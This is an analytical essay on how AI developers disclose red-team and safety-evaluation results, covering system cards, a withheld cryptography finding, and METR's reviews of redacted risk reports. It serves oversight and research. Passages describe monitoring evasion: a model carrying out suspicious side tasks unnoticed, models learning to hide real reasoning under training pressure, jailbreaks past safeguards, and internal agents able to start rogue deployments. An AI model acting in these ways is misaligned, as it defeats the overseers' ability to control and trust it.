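In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues addressed an earlier obstacle, which was that developers could punish outsiders for looking for flaws. Developers' terms of service forbade many of the requests a safety tester has to make. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that developers promise not to sue people who do such research in good faith and follow disclosure rules. It also proposed that developers protect these researchers from losing their accounts, since testing a hosted model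 requires an account.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addressed what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programs with broad scope and legal protection, and a way to pass reports to every developer whose models might be affected. The last would fill the role that CERT/CC plays for software.

Channels for reporting AI flaws now exist, but most of those compared in *FLARE-AI* collect too little detail to identify the system tested. Developers have gone further in setting rules for flaws they find in other people's products. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws in other organizations' software, including those that AI tools find. OpenAI announced the policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), reasoning that such disclosure will become necessary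 as AI systems grow more capable.

Anthropic pays researchers who report flaws in its own systems through a program on the platform HackerOne. The program's terms support publication in principle, but ask researchers not to disclose even that a flaw exists until the company gives written permission. Under Project Zero's trial, by contrast, the public would know within about a week that a report had been filed. Anthropic's rule protects better against a clumsy announcement, but outsiders can't see how many reports are waiting or for how long.

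### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Programmers therefore have to replace the affected methods because an ordinary update can't repair them. Replacements already exist in post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The statement says that these methods rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

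| Question | Answer in the joint statement |
|---|---|
| Which methods are weak? | "Some" of those that protect the internet, none of them named |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
| When did the companies find the weaknesses? | "In recent months," with the exact timelines withheld |
| Did both companies find the same weakness? | Not stated |
| How urgent is the problem? | No immediate threat to the public |
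| What will the companies do? | Move their own systems to the new methods by mid-2027, instead of several years from now |
| When will they publish the details? | No date given |

The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. In the shopping-software case, the vendor hears first because only the vendor can write the fix. A weakness in mathematics has no vendor, and everyone who uses the method has to replace it, so telling all of them would amount to publication. The government can coordinate the change, but it also has an interest in secrecy because the National Security Agency breaks other people's codes as well as protecting American communications. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, and concedes that only people with access to classified information can answer.

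The public had learned of the discovery in pieces during the preceding week. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On December 2, the NSA and two other US offices disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries about cryptography in current use, which posed no "immediate and widespread threat." *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. People easily confused the published attack with the secret discoveries. On December 3, NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, announced that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in the post-quantum methods. Soghoian thinks NIST was referring only to the published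 attack.

After the government's warning, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cryptocurrency prices plunged and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Willis had hoped in 2025 that the industry would no longer be alarmed merely to hear that a flaw exists. But Project Zero's notices name a product and a deadline, so most readers can see that a notice doesn't concern them, whereas the government's warning named neither and could have applied to nearly everyone.

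Specialists began to guess which methods were affected. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the government or the companies had briefed his firm. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that the problem affects RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of older methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the methods singled out in the NSA's guidance that one common kind of elliptic curve might be the weak one. Nobody has confirmed this. His reasoning shows how hard it is to warn people without revealing where the flaw is, because advice about what to replace also hints at what is weak.

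Readers who can't see the method got their clearest outside confirmation from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid." Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse also said the discovery concerned methods in current use and was separate from the attack published that Monday. Whitehouse would not name the methods or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

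The NCSC has expert staff, doesn't depend on either AI company, and would damage its reputation by vouching for a false result, so its confirmation makes it much less likely that the companies misunderstood or invented the finding. However, Whitehouse said the agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and it is unclear from the public account whether British specialists checked the mathematics themselves. If the agency relied on American experts instead, its confirmation only repeats their judgment and doesn't give readers independent verification of a result they can't reproduce.

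The two companies' separate discoveries could be a second check, but only if both found the same weakness without sharing their work. In that case, an error is unlikely, and someone else will probably find the weakness too. The companies could add one sentence telling readers whether the weaknesses were the same, which would give an attacker very little help.

Organizations' actions are also evidence, because moving to new cryptography is expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their moves forward by years, which they would be unlikely to do if they doubted the finding. But the NCSC has kept its timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to change by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. Together, this evidence suggests a real weakness that is difficult or costly to exploit, though the companies may also have been preparing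 for quantum computers or for further discoveries by their own models.

Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a simplified version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, explains that outsiders could verify the HAWK attack far more easily than the AES one. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version of the method, so anyone with the code could watch it recover secret keys. The AES result was a subtler gain in speed. A computer can check a proof of such a result, but experts still have to confirm that the proof addresses the right question. Readers don't know which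 kind of result the December findings are, or how hard they were for the government's experts to check.

An ordinary disclosure deadline would be hard to apply here. Once shops have updated their software, a thief gains little from reading about the old flaw. But the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A message recorded in 2026 will still be protected only by the old encryption method after its sender has moved to a new one. Publishing the attack could therefore expose years of stored messages even after everyone has switched. The companies have not said what event or date would end the secrecy.

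## What system cards say about red-team results they withhold

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, is an early example of a developer showing some dangerous results and cutting others. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model in areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk. The card shows harmful requests alongside answers from an early version of GPT-4 and from the released version. Readers can see the early version comply and the released one refuse, although OpenAI cut some of the harmful answers short.

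OpenAI published a stand-in example for one chemistry result. A tester had connected GPT-4 to chemistry software, and the model found a substitute compound that was for sale. The published example starts from a harmless leukemia drug. Readers could check that example, but they had to trust OpenAI's warning that someone could do the same with a dangerous compound.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also left out the model's size, training data and training method. The company cited competition and safety as reasons.

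### Three results from one card

System cards have since become much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. About three of those pages cover what people achieved with the model in biology and chemistry.

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions that followed on November 9. A result for Mythos shows what the model can do, but a reader also needs to know whether Fable's safeguards would prevent the same result.

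The table shows how Anthropic reports results from three tests of Mythos 5.1. In the first, experts used the model to develop scenarios for catastrophic attacks and rated its help. In the second, teams of biologists used it to plan a defense against an invented crop disease. The third is ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks.

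| | Expert ratings | Crop-disease exercise | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Mostly an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 | Mostly an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| Safeguards | Off | Off | Off |
| Testers | Three chemistry experts; no number in the text for biology | Five biologists with PhDs, paired with specialists in using AI models | None; the model works alone |
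| Attempts | No number in the text; a chart has one dot per rating | Five teams, 16 hours | 410 runs on 41 flaws |
| Comparison | Earlier model, Mythos 5 | Plant-disease specialists against general microbiologists, all using the model | Earlier Claude models |
| Judging rule | Printed scales for help (0–4) and feasibility (0–3) | Independent graders; no scale printed | Automatic check that the attack works |
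| Outside party named | None | Frontier Design Group | The benchmark's two creators |
| Note that something was withheld | None | None | None |

Anthropic did not print the attack scenarios or the working exploits, but none of the three results includes a note about the omission. Unlike a redacted document, a summary doesn't mark where material was removed. Readers can guess that it leaves out dangerous passages, but they can't tell whether it also leaves out embarrassing ones.

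### What the biology results depend on

The printed scales let readers interpret each score without exposing any scenario. On the scale for help, 0 means nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave the model a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it 0.

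That disagreement covers most of the scale, and readers need to know what caused it. The third expert may have asked harder questions or had less practice with AI models. The model may also have refused to help, since Anthropic reports that the version with its safeguards removed still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic could publish how experienced the three experts were and how many times the model refused without endangering anyone.

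Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it. A model crosses CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, because it produces few original ideas, judges strategy poorly, and makes mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch.

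Most of the published scores for known weapons suggest that the model could be dangerous. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. The reassuring conclusion about new weapons depends much more on testers' opinions of conversations the public can't read. Anthropic also ran two automated tests for the new-weapons threshold, one of which compared the model with 57 people, but the reasons it gives for its conclusion mainly concern judgment and originality.

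Anthropic warns that some of the weaknesses, including overoptimistic plans and figures that turned out to be guesses, may be more pronounced in the version the experts tested than in the released model. If so, the released model could be a somewhat better adviser than the one they criticized. Readers couldn't learn this from a card that said only "experts tested Mythos 5.1."

Small differences between models' scores are less reliable than they look. Anthropic had recently changed the software that runs the virology questions. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 under the old software (0.59 to 0.56) but lower under the new software (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic considers these changes unimportant for the risk, which is reasonable when both scores are far above the experts' average. But if it had published only the new scores, readers might have taken the models' ranking seriously.

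Another test measured whether the model could get around the screening of DNA orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens, well short of the 10 that Anthropic requires for even "low concern." Anthropic doubts this result because the automatic scoring can reject designs that would work and accept designs that wouldn't. The company plans to drop the test. Readers who saw only the score would have found it more reassuring than Anthropic did.

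### The missing control group

The crop-disease exercise tested whether generalists using the model could match specialists. Two of the five teams included plant-disease specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise.

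Five teams are too few to show that expertise no longer matters. The two specialist teams did not take the top two places, but even if they had, that would have been only weak evidence that expertise still mattered, because a random ranking would put them there one time in ten.

The comparison also doesn't measure the model's contribution, because every team used it. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but they didn't try it that way.

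Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Mythos 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes parts of the November card's account of it. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other concerned rare earths. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 22 describes Opus 5.5 as differing only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in this area. If the teams used the full 16 hours, or two working days, the estimate implies that the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so much of what the teams produced may not have worked.

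Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but asks what higher score would have crossed it. The complaint is fair because, unless Anthropic names a score in advance, it can call any score too low, and readers can't tell whether the exercise could have changed Anthropic's decision. Mowshowitz also doubts that such exercises would give warning before someone finds a way around the model's weaknesses.

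In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that many red-team exercises take place in private and reach the public only as "terse system card summaries with limited methodological detail." These exercises also tend to stop as soon as the model produces something harmful, without testing whether anyone could use it. And developers rarely measure what a determined person could do with a search engine and other ordinary tools. In Google's test of an early Gemini model, for example, experts judged the model's answers to 50 adversarial questions. This showed whether the answers were accurate, but not whether they would have made anyone more dangerous.

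Vaccaro and colleagues propose an experiment with three groups: people using ordinary tools without AI, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The main result is an uplift ratio, *U*, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds without the model and some succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability.

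A ratio published without its counts can mislead readers as badly as a bare success rate. Suppose 1 of 20 people completes a task without the model and 5 of 20 complete it with the model. The ratio is 5, but if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favor about 9% of the time. An infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without the model, can also occur by chance. If 5% of people can do the task unaided, a control group of 20 has a 36% chance of including no one who can.

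Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a study should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be worrying, such as a fivefold increase. To detect a rise from 5% to 25% that reliably, a developer would need roughly 80 people in each group, many more than took part in either of Anthropic's exercises. Recruiting 80 qualified biologists for each new model would be slow and expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that full studies can't keep up with releases, and propose using ordinary benchmark scores to predict when a new study is needed.

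The criticism applies more to the expert ratings for Mythos 5.1 than to the card as a whole. Anthropic gives a human baseline for the virology questions, recruited 57 people for comparison on the RNA design test, and lists "uplift trials" among its methods. But in its results for the tests run by people, it describes no group that worked without the model, and readers need that comparison most.

### Cyber results

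Readers can check more of the cyber results, because a computer can verify whether an attack on software works. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 produced a complete attack in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. Anthropic discloses the number of flaws, the length limit for each run, and that all safeguards were off. The flaws are in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and all have fixes, so another laboratory can run the same test.

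In half of the 410 runs, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt, and in the other half, the software prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early. Readers can't work out from the total how often the model succeeds without that prompt. The prompt probably made only a modest difference, since the average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16 intermediate goals.

The total also doesn't show how the successes were spread across the flaws. Each flaw had 10 runs, so the 222 successes could have come from as few as 23 flaws or as many as 41. If results for the same flaw had a correlation of 0.5, the 410 runs would carry about as much information as 75 independent ones, and the 95% interval would widen from about 49–59% to about 43–65%. Publishing the number of successes for each flaw would show the spread, with little risk when the flaws have fixes.

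Counts also let readers test Anthropic's claims about progress. In a second evaluation, models looked for flaws in widely used open-source software and tried to exploit them, from about 830 starting points. Mythos 5.1 earned the top score 17 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a step up from both earlier models. The lead over Opus 5 is convincing, but if Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 were equally able, Mythos 5.1 would still lead by at least this much about 29% of the time, assuming each success is independent. All three models found some flaw in close to 80% of trials, so any improvement was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

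None of these figures describes Fable 5.1, the version most people use. Anthropic doesn't report Fable's cyber scores because its filters consistently detected the tests and passed the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic directs readers to the older model's results instead. Those results are a sensible substitute for someone who uses Fable normally, but the Mythos results are the right ones for an attacker who gets past the filters and reaches the full model.

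In the card's summary, Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak," meaning a way around the safeguards that would do the most serious damage. The summary for Opus 5.5 uses almost the same sentence. Neither summary includes how many people tried to find one or how long they spent.

Government testers can supply a result that doesn't come from the developer. The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company and industrial networks and measures how far a model gets in taking them over. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos had completed Cooling Tower, the institute's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

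With 10 attempts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The institute published a chart for another simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network, showing each model's progress against the amount of text it processed. Readers can use the chart to estimate how much computing an attack would need.

These results are limited evidence about real companies because the tests had no active defenders, whom a real attacker would often have to evade. The institute was building harder simulations that would include them. Publishing this limitation doesn't make an attack easier. There is a better reason to withhold a full map of the simulated network, since publishing it might spoil the test for later models.

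### Cards that change after publication

In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red teams. It also reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests. The two claims are more informative together, because a developer can easily improve one measure by making the other worse. But they give only the direction of the change, and a model can be safer than its predecessor and still fail often. Readers have to look to the full card for the size of the improvement.

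OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page with a change log. OpenAI published it on September 3 and revised it on September 9 to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model. The revision also explained how one test, a honeypot designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, related to the training and to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

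This detail affects how much the tests prove, because training on similar situations could inflate the result of an existing test. OpenAI also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." People who read the card in its first six days, before these additions, had less reason to be cautious.

The log shows that the text changed, when, and roughly how. Without one, a company could replace the file and remove a result without a record of the change. Readers still need a saved copy to see the original wording, and critics who quote a card should give the date of the version.

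### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to make gaps in these cards easier to spot. It applies to chemical and biological evaluations and covers six subjects:

- how the test relates to a real threat
- how its creators built and graded it
- how thoroughly the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities
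- how the model performed
- how people or other baselines performed
- how the developer interpreted the result

A developer can withhold every question and still disclose, without releasing dangerous details, how many there were, who wrote them, how often the graders agreed, which tools the model had, and what score would have changed the developer's decision. A grading rule can also be safe to publish. Anthropic's scale for expert help, for example, describes the value of the information without revealing its content.

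Anthropic's reporting on the expert ratings for Mythos 5.1 covers these six subjects unevenly. Anthropic explains the threat, prints the grading scale, identifies the model version and its tools, and reports the scores and how it interpreted them. It doesn't give an unaided baseline, state in the text how many biology experts there were, or say what score would have led to a different decision. The reporting on the virology questions is more complete because it includes the experts' average and a threshold based on it.

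Even a complete card would not guarantee that a model is safe. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that nobody can test more than a small part of what a general-purpose model might do, so any conclusion about its future behavior is a prediction from a sample. They think red teaming has made developers' safety claims acceptable without proving them. If those claims are predictions from a sample, readers need to know what was in it, which strengthens the case for publishing methods.

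### The case for leaving details out

The developers' case for withholding details is strongest for the expert scenarios. Anthropic reports that its experts rated the catastrophic plans they had developed with Mythos 5.1 as largely feasible. Publishing them would give the public plans for mass killing that specialists had already checked. The experts' criticisms could also be dangerous, because they would show an attacker what to correct. Giving ordinary readers more evidence would not justify publishing either.

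The argument is weaker for some cyber results. Attacks on the ExploitBench flaws would mainly threaten people who haven't updated their browsers. The other evaluation used fully patched software, so some of the flaws the model found may still be unfixed. Anthropic has good reason to withhold those until someone fixes them.

The risk of helping attackers doesn't justify the omissions that most weaken these results, such as the number of biology experts, the hours they worked, and the performance of a control group. Attackers gain nothing from these facts. A developer may have commercial reasons to withhold them, or may not have thought them worth including.

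Developers can also reply that outside testers saw more than the public did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR could also use the model for 10 business days and read its written reasoning. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

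METR's statement, which Anthropic printed in the card, includes remarks that a company would be unlikely to write about itself. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model specifically for tasks like the one it did best on. It also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model sped up their work. These remarks make the favorable conclusion more credible because they suggest METR was free to disagree.

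But METR's access supports only the conclusions that METR reached. Its assessment was about AI research and did not cover weapons. METR also says it did not set out to verify whether the model stayed below any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the card. An outsider's greater access therefore supports the biology ratings only if that outsider examined them. The card refers readers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for its fuller argument about safeguards. That report has a section on redaction, and outside reviewers can examine a less redacted version.

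In a footnote, METR says it also used another source of information that it was "not able to disclose at this time." The source gave METR more confidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The footnote is more informative than saying nothing, as with the expert ratings, because readers learn that the source exists and how METR used it. They don't learn what kind of source it was, who required the secrecy, or why.

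The omission matters because METR's conclusion is about that upper limit. If the visible evidence was enough to support the conclusion, the hidden source only added some confidence, and readers lose little. If METR would have been undecided without the hidden source, the public conclusion depends on evidence that outsiders can't assess. METR could have told readers which was true without identifying the source.

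## What outside reviewers add when they read the unredacted report

METR's footnote left readers unsure whether its conclusion depended on evidence they couldn't see. A reviewer who has read the private version of a report can answer that question without revealing the evidence. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in this way since October 2025. It usually adds a redaction statement, a published note on whether the company removed anything and whether the removal affects the conclusions. The risk reports use many kinds of evidence besides red-team results, but readers of a redacted red-team finding face the same problem.

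### The first review

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. On August 20, it gave a small team at METR the draft, its proposed cuts and the replacement wording. It also showed the cut text to its technical staff, including an internal team that stress-tests its safety arguments, and asked both that team and METR whether the cuts were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

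METR's reviewers judged the redactions by four criteria in their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They used the same four in their *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which concerned a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Criterion | Question | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Fairly small cuts about training data, training methods, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
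| Justification | Do the published reasons fit the removed text? | Yes | Broadly, though METR would have changed one label |
| Balance | Is the cut reasonable, given the public's interest in openness? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Does the removed text bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | Two items mattered to METR's assessment | The cuts had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

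A reviewer who confirms that the stated reason for a redaction is true removes the suspicion that it was an excuse. If the reviewer also reports whether the hidden text is material to the report's conclusions, readers learn something about the text itself.

A redaction is material if the hidden text bears on whether the report's conclusion is right. METR's criterion is worded more narrowly and covers only points on which METR disagreed with Anthropic, but hidden text can also be the reason a reviewer agrees. METR's 2025 answer covered that case too, because both items it called material supported Anthropic's argument.

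Anthropic marked where it made each cut, and METR confirmed this after comparing the two versions. Readers could therefore trust that the unmarked pages matched the private draft. They still couldn't know what Anthropic had left out of the draft itself, because any such omissions would not be marked.

METR's review led Anthropic to change one redaction. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically different from Opus 4. METR considered this evidence especially important and recommended that Anthropic summarize it. The final report states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute," the computation needed to match a model's performance using fixed methods, and that METR received some details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4. The estimate and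 the details stayed private, which METR thought appropriate.

Readers of the summary learn what kind of evidence supports the claim and that an outsider has seen it. But METR could not directly check the estimate. Anthropic explained some of its method, and METR had to take the resulting figures largely on trust, so its review does not give the public independent verification of the estimate.

METR's questions also exposed an error. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning, the text a model produces while working on a problem. A model penalized for what it writes there may learn to leave out its real reasons, which would make innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later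 published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

METR probably would not have found this error if it had only compared the public and private texts, because the error was in an answer Anthropic had given with apparent confidence. Anthropic seems to have been mistaken rather than deceptive, since it checked again when asked and reported a result that weakened its own case.

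Anthropic also corrected many other problems in the draft. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one lists 9 minor and 3 significant, some of them new. Readers got a better report but could not see how flawed the draft had been, which would help them judge the many system cards that no outsider reviews before publication. In 2026, METR started listing the issues it had dropped after Anthropic made changes. For the March report, these were two significant issues, six minor ones and one already resolved in private correspondence.

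### The assurance checklist

Reviewers can't ask about a test they don't know exists, the way they can ask about a blacked-out passage. To address this, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist in 2025, a list of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR had used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

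Some assumptions were specific, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities under test. A broader one was that METR had received everything Anthropic knew of that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

The catch-all assumption makes it harder for a company to withhold evidence quietly. Without it, the company can leave out a worrying experiment without making a false statement, and later explain that nobody asked. Once the company has confirmed the assumption in writing, leaving out the experiment makes that confirmation false, and some of its employees will know it is false.

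METR published the list of assumptions but did not disclose which ones Anthropic had confirmed. The public can judge whether METR asked good questions, but for most of them it can't tell whether Anthropic's answer was reassuring.

METR tried to check Anthropic's answers in two ways. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew of an error could object, and it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. When METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's answers.

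One interview is a weak check. Suppose an answer is wrong, and a fifth of the employees whom METR might interview know this and would mention it. Interviewing one employee at random would have a 20% chance of exposing the error, while interviewing ten would have a chance of about 89%. Volunteers also aren't a random sample, since they may be unusually loyal to the company or unusually eager to complain about it.

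### Marked cuts and unmarked omissions

By March 2026, the stated reasons for redactions had become specific enough for METR to correct them. Anthropic explained each of the five redactions in its Opus 4.6 report in a footnote. It attributed four to protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of those passages contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate. Both corrections are small, but readers could not have made them from the public text alone.

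METR's review of the five passages covered only part of what Anthropic had withheld. METR had asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, and some of Anthropic's answers never entered the report. Several of those answers had changed METR's opinion, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published them. It marked the issues that it had dropped or downgraded because of private correspondence, so readers could at least see where unpublished answers had affected its conclusions.

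METR also published a few of the answers itself. An automated check had failed to run on 4% of Anthropic's training tasks, though people at Anthropic had looked over those tasks. Anthropic also told METR that an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments, and a company's own report would rarely include that second inference.

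In March and April, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about whether AI might soon automate scientific research. Anthropic had marked an appendix elsewhere in the report as redacted, but it did not ask METR to comment on any cuts in this section. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of 16 employees. METR had no cuts to which it could apply its four criteria, and it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

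The survey was the main evidence in the section, and its published summary was wrong. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 had at first given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. Anthropic counted one of these five as a no, but METR learned in correspondence that this person had never directly answered the question.

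Anthropic also gave METR the survey's questions, which the public had not seen. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was that success within three months was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50%. An employee who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon do a researcher's job would have chosen it. The other 15 answers could therefore have come from employees who were quite worried. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and METR thought this might nudge them toward reassuring answers.

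METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as written and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first, which discusses the miscount. In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It based its own conclusion on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have assumed that METR had relied on the report's evidence.

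A redaction review could cover unmarked omissions if the reviewer listed all the unpublished evidence behind each main conclusion. For the online store, an auditor might report that the claim "no customer was harmed" depended on a server log that the store had neither published nor mentioned.

### A study that companies could leave silently

In February 2026, METR also began a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment," in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also includes findings, some previously unpublished, from a red-team exercise that an Anthropic employee had started separately.

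The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could leave the study without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so a reader who sees four names can't infer that only four companies took part. A company that disliked its results could have left, making the remaining ones look better than the industry as a whole. A future agreement could let METR publish how many companies began the study without naming those that left.

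Companies could also redact or anonymize their private information. METR noted this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It says in its redaction statement that nothing removed elsewhere was important to those conclusions, but that companies did remove a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, which it did not mark. Readers therefore know about the gaps METR considered important, but not how many others there were.

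METR was unusually open about holding back. It depends on good relations with the companies, and this affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. Such omissions are harder to detect than redactions because the reviewer leaves the material out before the company sees the draft.

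METR concluded in the published report that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not ones that could withstand serious efforts to stop them. Four companies stayed in the study despite that conclusion, so the right to leave evidently didn't limit the report to good news. It may have affected the details more than the main result.

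### Two reviews of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026, and included a review written by one of its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, chat channels and computer code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took the model 24 minutes, and Anthropic printed it at the end of the report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

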